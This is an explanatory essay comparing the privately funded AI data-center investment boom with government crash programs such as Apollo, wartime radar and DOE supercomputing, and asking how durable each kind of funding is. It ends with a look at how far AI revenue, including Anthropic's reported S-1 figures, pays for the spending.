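# How the private AI investment surge differs from state crash programs, and whether it will last longer

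## Two ways of paying for a technology surge

A state crash program is a government effort that concentrates money and people on one technical goal under time pressure. The best-known American examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Congress paid for both through appropriations, which are sums that a legislature allows an agency to spend, usually in a new vote each year. The government was also the customer for the results. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), written for the US Congress's research service, noted that both programs had a single clear goal and that funding for each rose rapidly and then fell rapidly.

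The building boom in artificial intelligence runs mostly on private money. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. They buy chips, buildings and power equipment. They use some of the resulting compute, or processing capacity, themselves and rent out the rest, partly to frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. The hyperscalers fund this spending from earnings, saved cash and, increasingly, money from investors and lenders. No legislature votes on the total, and nobody has set a goal that would end the spending, but the companies and their backers expect a profit. It is an open question whether funding the AI surge this way will make it last longer than a state program or end sooner.

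### The accounts behind the spending

Revenue is the money customers pay a company over a given period. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last more than a year, which for AI means mainly chips, data centers and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings or outside money. Amazon's free cash flow, for example, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), even though demand for its cloud services stayed high.

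Depreciation is the yearly loss of an asset's value through wear or obsolescence. According to company remarks in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Alphabet assumes that its servers and networking equipment last six years and its data centers seven to 40. If a company pays $60 billion for servers with a six-year life, its free cash flow drops by the full $60 billion in the year of purchase, but its profit drops by only $10 billion a year because accountants spread the cost over the servers' life. During a boom, profit can therefore look healthy well after free cash flow has turned negative.

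If the company buys another $60 billion of servers every year, depreciation climbs until it equals the purchases in the sixth year. From then on, each new server replaces an old one, and the fleet stops growing even though spending stays the same. Analysts therefore watch the ratio of capex to depreciation, because a high ratio means that most of the money is adding capacity rather than replacing it. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that the ratio has already passed its peaks from the dot-com era and the Great Recession. According to the same analysis, past investment cycles turned when the return on the next investment no longer exceeded the cost of financing it.

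### Why the source of money matters for forecasts

Much of AI's steady progress has come from fast growth in spending on compute. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly the fivefold total (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). Measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits compounding growth, about three-quarters of the increase comes from bigger budgets, though this split is approximate because the figures don't cover exactly the same period. If training budgets stood still and chips kept improving at the same pace, training compute would double every 1.7 years instead of about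 every five months.

A forecast that simply extends the trend in AI capabilities therefore assumes that the money keeps growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if it doesn't. They measured progress by the "time horizon" of the evaluation group METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% success. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve as researchers spend compute on experiments. Compute enters twice, and the result is a proportion:

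growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β converts growth in experimental compute into growth in algorithmic quality. If these numbers stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The three researchers illustrate this with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. That slowdown would delay agents that complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

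The proportion matters more than the exact dates, but it is uncertain. Direct evidence for a constant γ comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the relation was nearly linear but flattened somewhat at the top. I think most readers would agree that the model's treatment of labor is a bigger weakness.

The main version leaves out research labor, so it rules out the possibility that AI systems do research and improve algorithms quickly without more chips. If that happens on a large scale, progress will depend less on money.

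### How large the surge is

Spending as a share of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, is a workable way to compare efforts 80 years apart. The table compares Stine's figures for the two state programs with those from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which adds up the capex of the five hyperscalers from company filings and forecasts.

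| Effort | Year | Spending, in dollars of the time | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 1946 | part of $2.2 billion over five years | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4% |
| Capex of five hyperscalers | 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| Capex of five hyperscalers | 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| Capex of five hyperscalers | 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
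| Capex of five hyperscalers | 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

At face value, AI capex in 2026 takes six times as large a share of the economy as either state program did at its peak. Several factors distort this comparison, some overstating the gap and others understating it.

The company totals include spending worldwide, while the GDP figure covers only the United States. A data center that Microsoft builds in Ireland, for example, raises the capex total but adds nothing to US output. The equipment in American data centers is also largely imported. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) calculated that AI investment net of imports contributed only 0.3 percentage points to the 4.4% annualized growth of the US economy in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI measures purely domestic investment by using national statistics to add up data center construction, networking equipment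 and computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend.

Company capex also includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. The five firms were already spending about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, before the steep rise. Subtracting the whole 2022 total as ordinary business lowers the 2026 share from 2.4% to about 1.9%, still nearly five times Apollo's peak. This probably subtracts too much, since some of the 2022 money went to AI. The five-firm total also leaves out other builders. Wachter and Wachter count another $38 billion in 2025 from xAI and four smaller data center operators.

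Capex estimates also depend on what is counted. For the same five firms in 2025, Wachter and Wachter report $381 billion, Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives nearly half a trillion. Epoch AI's figure adds new finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like purchases on credit. Fiscal years probably explain some of the remaining gap, because Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May. The GDP estimates are uncertain too. Wachter and Wachter assumed that GDP in current dollars would grow 3% a year, but BEA (2026), the US agency that compiles the national accounts, measured an annual rate of 8.0% in the second quarter of 2026, most of it inflation. The shares for 2026 and 2027 may therefore be slightly too high.

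Comparing one year of AI spending with the whole Apollo program can also mislead. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The hyperscalers are spending more than twice that in 2026 alone, but Apollo's costs were spread over 14 years in a much smaller economy, where each dollar was a larger share of output. The inflation adjustment adds further uncertainty. Stine estimated the program's cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, starting from a lower official total and using a general price index, while the Planetary Society used NASA's own index for aerospace costs.

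Shares of GDP don't show how large the spending is relative to the payer's budget. At their peaks, Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending and the Manhattan Project 1%. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, so it invested about 120% of the cash its operations produced, though a European fine and a large inventory bill raised that percentage. The US government chose to stop funding Apollo when it could still afford it, whereas the hyperscalers want to keep investing even though some already spend more than they bring in.

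### Spending in late 2026 and forecasts for 2027

By late October 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in the year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Their combined plans had risen from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion, a range that both Fitzgerald and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) give. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected from Oracle brings the total to roughly $800 billion, or 2.5% of GDP on their assumptions. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

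No company has issued a formal figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate of $1,090 billion on contracts, lease commitments and revenue plans, and the analyst forecasts that Vanguard compiled come to about the same, $1.1 trillion. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion, but for nine companies, four of them Chinese. The 2026 total for the same group is $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Part of the increase will pay for more expensive equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), so compute will grow by less than the dollar figures suggest.

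### Three meanings of "durable"

A technology surge can last in three senses: spending can stay high, spending can keep growing, or the technology can keep improving whatever happens to spending. A surge may last in one sense but not in another.

Vanguard's current forecast for the hyperscalers is an example. Capex rises by 87% in 2026 and by about 40% in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Baynes (2026), an investment strategist at Vanguard, sees little evidence of an imminent slowdown in this forecast, which is reasonable for a bond investor who wants to know how much the companies will borrow. For someone forecasting AI capabilities, however, flat spending after 2027 is a sharp slowdown, because the past growth in compute depended on budgets that rose every year. The forecast for the later years is very uncertain, since companies raised their 2026 plans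 by at least $80 billion between January and October and have not yet given figures for 2027.

If spending levelled off at more than a trillion dollars a year and chips kept improving by 49% a year per dollar, each year's purchases would still provide about 50% more compute than the previous year's. Growth is much faster now, with the compute sold each quarter increasing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. A single developer can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can expand only as fast as the total supply.

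The technology can improve on a flat budget too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the price of achieving a given score on a graduate-level science test about threefold a year, and that better hardware cuts it by a further factor of 1.3. Together they make the same result about three-quarters cheaper after a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures concern the cost of using existing abilities, not the development of new ones. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithms improve through experiments on ever more compute, a long freeze in spending would slow the efficiency gains as well.

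Spending can also rise without buying much progress if higher prices absorb the extra money. Memory prices more than tripled in the year to early 2026, according to Apricitas. And spending can fall while the technology advances. Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, because the most expensive development work came early. Frontier AI has had no such decline in spending so far, and the cost of training is still rising 3.5-fold a year.

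## How three state programs were funded and how they ended

Many people can reduce an American government program's yearly budget before any money reaches a contractor. *Funding the Project*, American Spacecraft's account of how NASA's projects got their money, describes the steps. Almost a year before the fiscal year starts, the program's managers estimate what they will need. Their agency includes the estimate in its own total and sends it to the president's budget office, which decides how much of that total goes into the president's request to Congress. Committees in both houses hold hearings, and both houses vote. Congress then passes an authorization act, which sets a limit for each item, and after that the appropriation.

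*Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) separates four sums: what the agency requests, what Congress appropriates, what the agency commits by signing contracts, and what it finally pays out. The agency can sign new contracts only after Congress appropriates the money. The date of the Moon program's peak depends on which sum is used. Congress's appropriations to NASA peaked in fiscal 1965, at $5.25 billion, while spending on Apollo peaked in 1966. Dreier also warns against a table of Apollo "appropriations" on NASA's history website, which mixes requests with signed contracts and leaves out all overhead.

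The funding cycle normally begins with a political goal, such as a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Until the agency reaches the goal or the president drops it, managers can use it to justify each year's budget request. After that, they need a new goal, or the next request shrinks.

NASA was already struggling to fund a successor to Apollo years before the first Moon landing. According to American Spacecraft's *Apollo Applications*, in 1965 George Mueller, who ran crewed spaceflight at NASA, wanted $450 million for the Apollo Applications program in fiscal 1967, which began in July 1966. The program planned to use Apollo's rockets and spacecraft for orbital laboratories and longer stays on the Moon. Budget officials had about $100 million in mind but agreed to listen to arguments for $250 million. Mueller thought that was too little, but he couldn't persuade NASA's leaders to ask for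 more.

In November the budget office offered NASA $5.1 billion, against the $5.76 billion it wanted, and cut $222 million from crewed spaceflight. Since nobody would cut Apollo, the reduction came out of Apollo Applications. NASA's head, James Webb, appealed to President Lyndon Johnson at his Texas ranch in December, without success. The request that went to Congress included $42 million for Apollo Applications, so more than 90% of Mueller's figure had been cut before Congress voted.

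A program that needs growing budgets therefore has to win agreement every year from its managers, the head of the agency, the budget office, the president and both houses of Congress, and its funding can fall even if nobody cancels the program.

### Apollo

John F. Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961 for geopolitical reasons, although polls showed that most Americans opposed spending the sums it would take. NASA's appropriation rose more than fivefold, from $964 million in fiscal 1961 to $5.1 billion in fiscal 1964. Apollo cost $25.8 billion, most of it for hardware. By The Planetary Society's count, $9.4 billion went to rockets, $8.1 billion to spacecraft, $3.1 billion to development and operations, and $5.2 billion to ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The often-cited figure of about $20 billion leaves out that $5.2 billion. Adding Gemini, the two-person flights that practiced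 docking in orbit, and the robotic probes that mapped the Moon brings the total to $28 billion, nearly three-fifths of NASA's spending in those years.

Apollo's total cost is fairly certain. Dreier's reconstruction from yearly budget documents is within 1.6% of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. The breakdown is less certain, because NASA's estimators noted at an undated meeting on Apollo's costs that their figures typically disagreed by 15–20%.

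In 1966 NASA received nearly 4.4% of all federal spending and 19% of non-defense discretionary spending, according to *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon 2014), a study of why the United States stopped exploring after the Moon. Discretionary spending is the part of the budget that Congress sets by yearly votes, unlike pensions and other entitlements, which continue under standing law. Logsdon prefers the 19% figure because NASA competes for money within the non-defense discretionary budget.

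Some of the decline in NASA's budget after 1966 would have happened under any president, since Apollo's most expensive development work was ending. To keep the budget level, the government would have had to start developing something else. The decisions that shaped the next decade were therefore about what would follow Apollo, and Johnson was the first president to face them.

By 1967 the Vietnam War and Johnson's domestic programs were competing for the same money. NASA asked for $5.1 billion for fiscal 1968, and Congress cut $517 million. When Johnson signed NASA's authorization bill in August, he indicated that he wouldn't oppose the cuts, because the federal deficit might reach $29 billion instead of the $8.1 billion forecast early in the year. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, gives Webb's November breakdown for the Senate. Apollo lost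 2% of its request, space science 22%, and Apollo Applications 31%, while Voyager, a planned robotic mission to Mars, received nothing. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* reports a deeper cut to Apollo Applications, from $454.7 million to $253 million, or 44%. The two figures probably come from different stages of the same budget year.

Webb then limited how long Apollo could last. NASA had ordered 15 Saturn V rockets, the only American rocket able to carry a crew to the Moon, with an option for more. On August 1, 1968, he refused to pay for the parts that manufacturers would have had to start on early for a sixteenth. NASA's *50 Years Ago* describes this as essentially shutting down the assembly line. No crew had yet flown in an Apollo spacecraft, and the first landing was almost a year away. Unless someone paid to restart production, every lunar mission and every heavy space station would have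 to be launched with those 15 rockets.

Johnson left the choice of a post-Apollo goal to his successor, Richard Nixon. On August 4, 1969, two weeks after the first landing, NASA presented a plan for a crew to leave for Mars on November 12, 1981. Nixon rejected it within six months. He told Thomas Paine, who had replaced Webb, that polls and his own conversations showed that the public wanted cuts in space spending. In a March 1970 policy statement, he said that space spending had to fit "within a rigorous system of national priorities", and his administration then ranked it low.

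NASA's share of non-defense discretionary spending fell from 19% to just above 8% during Johnson's years, and then to about 6% by mid-1973 under Nixon. According to Logsdon, the first fall came from putting off a decision, whereas Nixon deliberately lowered NASA's priority.

NASA canceled the missions one or two at a time. On January 4, 1970, Paine gave up Apollo 20 so that its rocket could launch Skylab, the orbital workshop that Apollo Applications had been reduced to. By June, according to American Spacecraft's *Managing the Design Phase*, he had conceded that there would be no more Saturn rockets and that at least one more lunar mission would have to be canceled. In September NASA canceled two. A *New York Times* editorial, quoted by Apollo Explorer, called this "penny-wise, pound-foolish", since the savings came to less than 2% of NASA's budget for fiscal 1971. That is at most about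 $66 million, compared with the billions already spent on developing the equipment.

Apollo 16 and 17 were also nearly cancelled. In August 1971 the administration's tentative plans eliminated both flights and removed or sharply reduced the rest of the crewed program. Caspar Weinberger, then deputy director of the budget office, objected in a confidential memorandum to Nixon, *Future of NASA* (Weinberger, 1971). He wrote that the administration was cutting NASA "because it is cuttable, not because it is doing a bad job", since its entire budget fell within the 28% of federal spending that the government could control. He warned that NASA's teams would be very hard to reassemble after a long stoppage. He also believed he could find savings elsewhere to keep NASA's budget at $3.3–3.4 billion, some $400–500 million above the existing plans. Nixon agreed, and both missions flew.

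The last crew left the Moon in December 1972. In its budget proposal the following year, NASA wrote that Apollo had achieved its planned objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required".

| Fiscal year | NASA appropriation, $ billion | In 2025 dollars, $ billion | Main decision affecting the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5.25 | 69.8 | Congress votes NASA's largest budget of the decade |
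| 1966 | 5.18 | 64.9 | Budget office reduces Apollo Applications' next request to $42 million |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 59.4 | NASA asks for $5.1 billion for fiscal 1968 |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 52.0 | Congress cuts $517 million and Johnson accepts |
| 1969 | 4.00 | 42.9 | Webb stops orders for further Saturn V rockets |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 37.6 | Nixon rejects the Mars plan; Paine gives up Apollo 20 |
| 1971 | 3.31 | 31.3 | NASA cancels two more landings |
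| 1972 | 3.31 | 29.6 | Nixon keeps Apollo 16 and 17 |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 28.8 | Apollo 17 makes the last landing |
| 1974 | 3.04 | 24.0 | NASA requests nothing for Apollo |

NASA's funding fell gradually. Its appropriation never dropped by more than 13% in a single year, or 18% after inflation, but over the whole period in the table it lost about two-thirds of its purchasing power. Contractors and engineers could see the decline coming, and Apollo still had enough money to finish its main task. NASA also survived as an agency, but its largest budget since then, in 1991, was only about half the 1960s peak in 2025 dollars.

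### Wartime radar

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started and stopped much faster than Apollo. In June 1940 a group of scientists led by Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, proposed a committee to put civilian researchers to work on weapons. President Franklin Roosevelt approved it at once and paid for it from his discretionary budget, so the first money needed no new vote in Congress. A year later a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, took over the committee's work, with money appropriated by Congress. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that spending grew from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third, and that the agency had spent $536 million by mid-1946.

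The agency bought research from universities and companies instead of doing the work itself. Its contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that it would extend them if the work went well. Researchers could start on a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was signed. The government could therefore start a project within days and easily stop one by not renewing its contract.

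The laboratory opened in October 1940 with a first contract of $455,000. Its task was to exploit the cavity magnetron, a British device that produced microwaves powerful enough for radar sets that could fit in aircraft. About 30 physicists were at work by mid-December. At its peak in 1945, the laboratory had 3,500 employees and was spending close to $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later grew out of it. MIT News gives a peak staff of nearly 4,000 and credits the laboratory with designing almost half of the radar that the Allies deployed in the war.

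Research was a small part of the cost. The laboratory received about $107 million in contracts over five years, while the United States spent nearly $3 billion on radar, 50% more than on atomic bombs, according to TIME's *Science* (1945). Most of the rest went to manufacturers, who built radar designed by this and other laboratories. The military paid for the development, ordered the equipment and used it.

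Many companies refused to work for the agency until it gave them first rights to patent their inventions. At the large university laboratories, including the one at MIT, the government remained the presumed owner of inventions because it had supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. It wanted to be sure it could use the inventions, and nobody expected license fees to pay for the next year's research.

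The laboratory was still getting busier in the summer of 1945. About a fifth of its technical staff time went to Project Cadillac, an airborne radar that let the Navy see low-flying Japanese aircraft beyond the horizon. Japan surrendered in August, and the laboratory closed on December 31. Its director, Lee DuBridge, described it as demobilizing after five years of intense work (*History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*), and most of the staff went back to universities. They had spent part of the final months writing down what they had learned, which eventually filled 28 published volumes. The physicist Isidor Rabi had proposed the series in 1944 because he feared that otherwise only Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, would know the whole technology.

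Public money for the field continued on a smaller scale. MIT had begun planning a peacetime successor in August 1944, and its Research Laboratory of Electronics opened in July 1946, mainly on military funds. But it was an academic center and could not replace a crash program of thousands of people. Large-scale funding returned only with a new threat, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In the early 1950s the government turned to MIT again to develop radar-based air defenses. The resulting Lincoln Laboratory took over many of the wartime laboratory's management methods and hired many of its former staff. Weinberger's worry about scattered teams was reasonable, but in this case large-scale work was able to resume after a gap of about six years, perhaps because most of the people had stayed in related work.

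Radar also kept developing outside government. *Crisis Innovation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of research on wartime science, reports that places with heavy wartime research funding continued to grow as technology centers. Preliminary evidence suggests that later federal research money doesn't explain this, because the growth doesn't vary with the number of government-funded patents in each place after the war. Skilled people and firms attracted others. But patents don't capture military purchases of finished equipment, which may have kept some of those firms in business.

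### Government supercomputers

Publicly funded supercomputing has no clear end point. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's warheads, needed another way to check that aging weapons would still work. In the mid-1990s it began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid computer makers to build machines powerful enough to simulate a nuclear explosion in detail. Intel built the first, ASCI Red, for Sandia National Laboratories, and it passed a trillion calculations per second in December 1996.

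The initiative's target was 100 trillion calculations per second, which IBM's ASCI Purple reached in 2005 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A program built like Apollo might have ended there, but this one continued as Advanced Simulation and Computing. It has since paid for several more generations of machines, up to El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024. The government keeps having reason to buy new machines because the warheads keep aging and computers wear out or become obsolete within a few years. The program is better described as a series of purchases than as a surge. Each machine has its own specification, competition between suppliers and funding from several years of appropriations, and Congress could end the series by declining to fund the next one.

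From 2016 to 2024, the Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project, which developed software and scientific applications and funded component research for computers capable of a billion billion calculations per second. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, crossed that threshold in May 2022. The department closed the project after it had delivered its planned software, but computer purchases continued because the department's laboratories made them under separate contracts.

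While these purchases continued, companies overtook the government as owners of computers for AI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), governments and universities held about 60% of the total performance of the largest AI machines in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The rest belongs jointly to owners from both sectors or to company projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The private share may be even higher, because companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do.

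Public capacity almost certainly grew over those six years, even though the public share shrank to a quarter of its former size. For that to happen, the total had to more than quadruple, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone. The public sector kept buying at something like its old pace while companies bought far more. Public researchers can also use more computing power than the public sector owns, since they can rent time on private machines through cloud services.

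The government has also begun to depend on private money for its own supercomputers. Companies had long built these machines, but mostly as paid suppliers. During the exascale project, the Department of Energy moved toward sharing costs. In 2017 it awarded six companies $258 million for research on components and required them to contribute at least 40% of their projects' costs. In October 2025 it went further and announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip maker AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge. The department hosts the machines, the companies supply the equipment and capital, and both sides share the computing time. That same month it announced a similar arrangement with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, including a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

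Partnerships let the department get large AI computers sooner and with smaller appropriations, but they also require companies to be willing to invest. Congress alone decided whether to fund the next machine when the government bought them outright. Companies are more likely to invest while the wider AI boom continues, so public computing is less of a fallback than it once was if private investment falls. The government could, however, return to buying machines outright.

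### Whether political choice ended them

People often contrast public programs with the AI surge by saying that the public ones ended by political choice. A fair test of this claim is whether the work would have continued if officials had wanted it to, with the need and the available money unchanged.

Apollo comes closest to passing the test. Canceling two missions saved less than 2% of one year's NASA budget, so the government could have afforded to fly them. In 1971, Weinberger wanted several hundred million dollars more for NASA and expected to find it. He said the agency's funding was being cut because it was easy to cut, which is unusually direct evidence from someone who took part in the decisions. But he was arguing for a larger budget, so he had reason to make the cuts sound arbitrary.

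The opposing case is that NASA never gave politicians a good enough reason to continue. In January 1966 Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Senate's space committee and generally supported the agency, told Webb that a post-Apollo program needed a major new goal rather than "loosely related scientific experiments". Two months later Robert Gilruth, the head of NASA's center for crewed spacecraft in Houston, objected to Apollo Applications in an eight-page letter. He thought that its high launch rate would dictate which missions NASA flew and that the program would do little to advance the technology. One of Nixon's aides later said that nobody had ever given the White House a compelling reason to push space.

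Logsdon criticizes what followed but allows that Nixon may have read public preferences correctly. Still, he does not think the outcome was inevitable. Kennedy had gone ahead in 1961 despite similar polls. Both presidents made a choice, and the difference by 1969 was that the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon. "Political choice" is therefore accurate for Apollo's successor and the canceled flights, but misleading for the Moon landing itself, which Congress protected until NASA achieved it. In the difficult budget of 1968, Apollo lost 2% while the programs meant to follow it lost a third or more.

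The premise fits radar less well. No president turned against it, and the emergency that had justified the spending was over. But not every laboratory that had depended on the war closed when it ended. The same wartime agency created the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to develop the proximity fuze, which used radio waves to set off a shell near its target, and that laboratory still operates. The Radiation Laboratory had borrowed its scientists from dozens of universities, and most of them went home. The emergency money stopped because the war ended, but the decision to disband the Radiation Laboratory had more to do with how it had recruited its staff.

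Exascale computing fails the test in a different way, because the project finished as the Department of Energy had planned. The weapons computing program has not ended. It has lasted for about three decades under presidents of both parties, which counts against the idea that public funding for technology is inherently fragile. Apollo after 1969 had neither a recurring need behind it nor a modest cost, but a program with both can last a long time on yearly votes. The need to check warheads comes back every year, and the weapons program costs little enough that nobody gains much by cutting it.

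### What the government got back

The government gained a great deal from all three programs: a victory in the space race, radar that helped defeat German submarines, and a way to maintain nuclear weapons without exploding them. But none of the programs produced revenue to pay for the next round. NASA would have earned nothing from a seventh moon landing, and the Navy made no money from better radar.

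Public programs can still pay off for the wider economy. In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute estimated that American spending on civilian space research between 1958 and 1969 had yielded a discounted return of 33%. If that is even roughly right, Apollo was a good investment for the country. But the gains went to companies and consumers throughout the economy. Some came back to the Treasury as taxes, but no rule directed that money to NASA, whose managers still had to argue for the next year's budget. In 1968 the physicist Ralph Lapp had argued that if NASA really earned such a return, it should be able to support itself as a private company. That doesn't follow, because many public investments, such as basic research, benefit people whom the investor can't charge. But Lapp had identified a real weakness, since NASA's success brought it prestige and a trained workforce but no income of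 its own.

Reaching the goal therefore put a program's funding at risk. Before July 1969, cutting Apollo's budget risked losing the race to the Moon, a loss politicians could see. Afterward, a cut risked only the benefits of further flights, which were harder to describe and easier to postpone. Radar also lost its strongest justification when Japan surrendered.

Apollo's contractors had a commercial reason to want more orders, but they could not keep the work going themselves because the government was the only buyer for a Moon rocket. In 1966 Mueller asked senior managers at the main contractors to judge five possible goals for a follow-on program, and they couldn't agree on one.

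Radar had other buyers. After the war, ships and aircraft around the world navigated with LORAN, which the Radiation Laboratory had developed, and companies built a microwave communications industry partly on wartime research. The knowledge stayed in use after the emergency contracts stopped because other customers were willing to pay for products based on it. The Saturn V had no customer besides NASA, and the two complete rockets left over at the end of the program became museum exhibits.

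## How far AI revenue pays for AI investment

Unlike a Moon rocket, a data center has paying customers, and their payments can help fund more data centers through a reinvestment loop. For example, a business that uses Anthropic's model Claude to write software pays for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Anthropic spends much of this income renting processing time from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies. The cloud companies use the rent to pay for staff, electricity and taxes, and can spend what remains on new chips and buildings to rent out.

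Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that customers move their data to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, and then run AI on that data (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). He said this also raises demand for ordinary computing and storage, and that AWS reinvests. He added that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers take the capacity almost at once.

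Money also leaves the loop, for example as wages and dividends, and enters it from investors and older businesses such as advertising. How far AI pays for itself depends on the size of these flows.

### Anthropic's income and costs

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About 80% came from businesses that pay by usage. Answering customers' requests cost $2.4 billion, only 2.35 times as much as a year earlier. These figures imply that this cost fell from almost 90% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 15% a year later.

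Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. After both bills, $4.2 billion remained for salaries, marketing and everything else. Anthropic can't sell Claude without paying the first bill, but it could cut development spending and keep selling its existing models, at least until rivals' models overtook them.

The company also says it earns more than $2 for every $1 it spends on computing infrastructure. The first-half figures give only about $1.35, so the company probably used a more recent period or a narrower definition of cost.

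Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow in the first half at positive $3.9 billion, although the accounts show a loss of about $80 billion. That loss came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record a larger obligation to the noteholders, but it paid no cash. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so on balance it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money.

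Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, reports revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. He also reports an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would mean a profit of about $1.8 billion. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so the full accounts could show a smaller profit or a loss.

Microsoft's accounts provide only indirect evidence about OpenAI's finances. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its results for July to September 2026, shows a net gain of $207 million from its investments in OpenAI, after a net loss of $3.1 billion a year earlier. The gain doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has become profitable, because a stake can also gain value when new investors pay a higher price for shares. The results don't include OpenAI's revenue or compute costs, and its margins may differ from Anthropic's.

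### Money that appears in two sets of accounts

A measure of total AI revenue should include only what final customers pay, because a developer's compute bill is also a cloud company's revenue. Adding Anthropic's first-half sales of $16.3 billion to the $12.1 billion its suppliers received for compute gives $28.4 billion, but Anthropic's customers paid only $16.3 billion. Including chip makers' sales to the cloud companies as well would count some of the same money a third time.

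Some cloud revenue comes from investors rather than final customers. When a developer spends more on compute than it earns, shareholders or lenders cover the difference, and the cloud company records the whole bill as sales. The cloud company can use the investor-funded part to buy chips, but that funding stops if investors lose interest. Anthropic's sales covered its compute bill in the first half of 2026, so its suppliers' income from it in that period depended mostly on demand from final customers.

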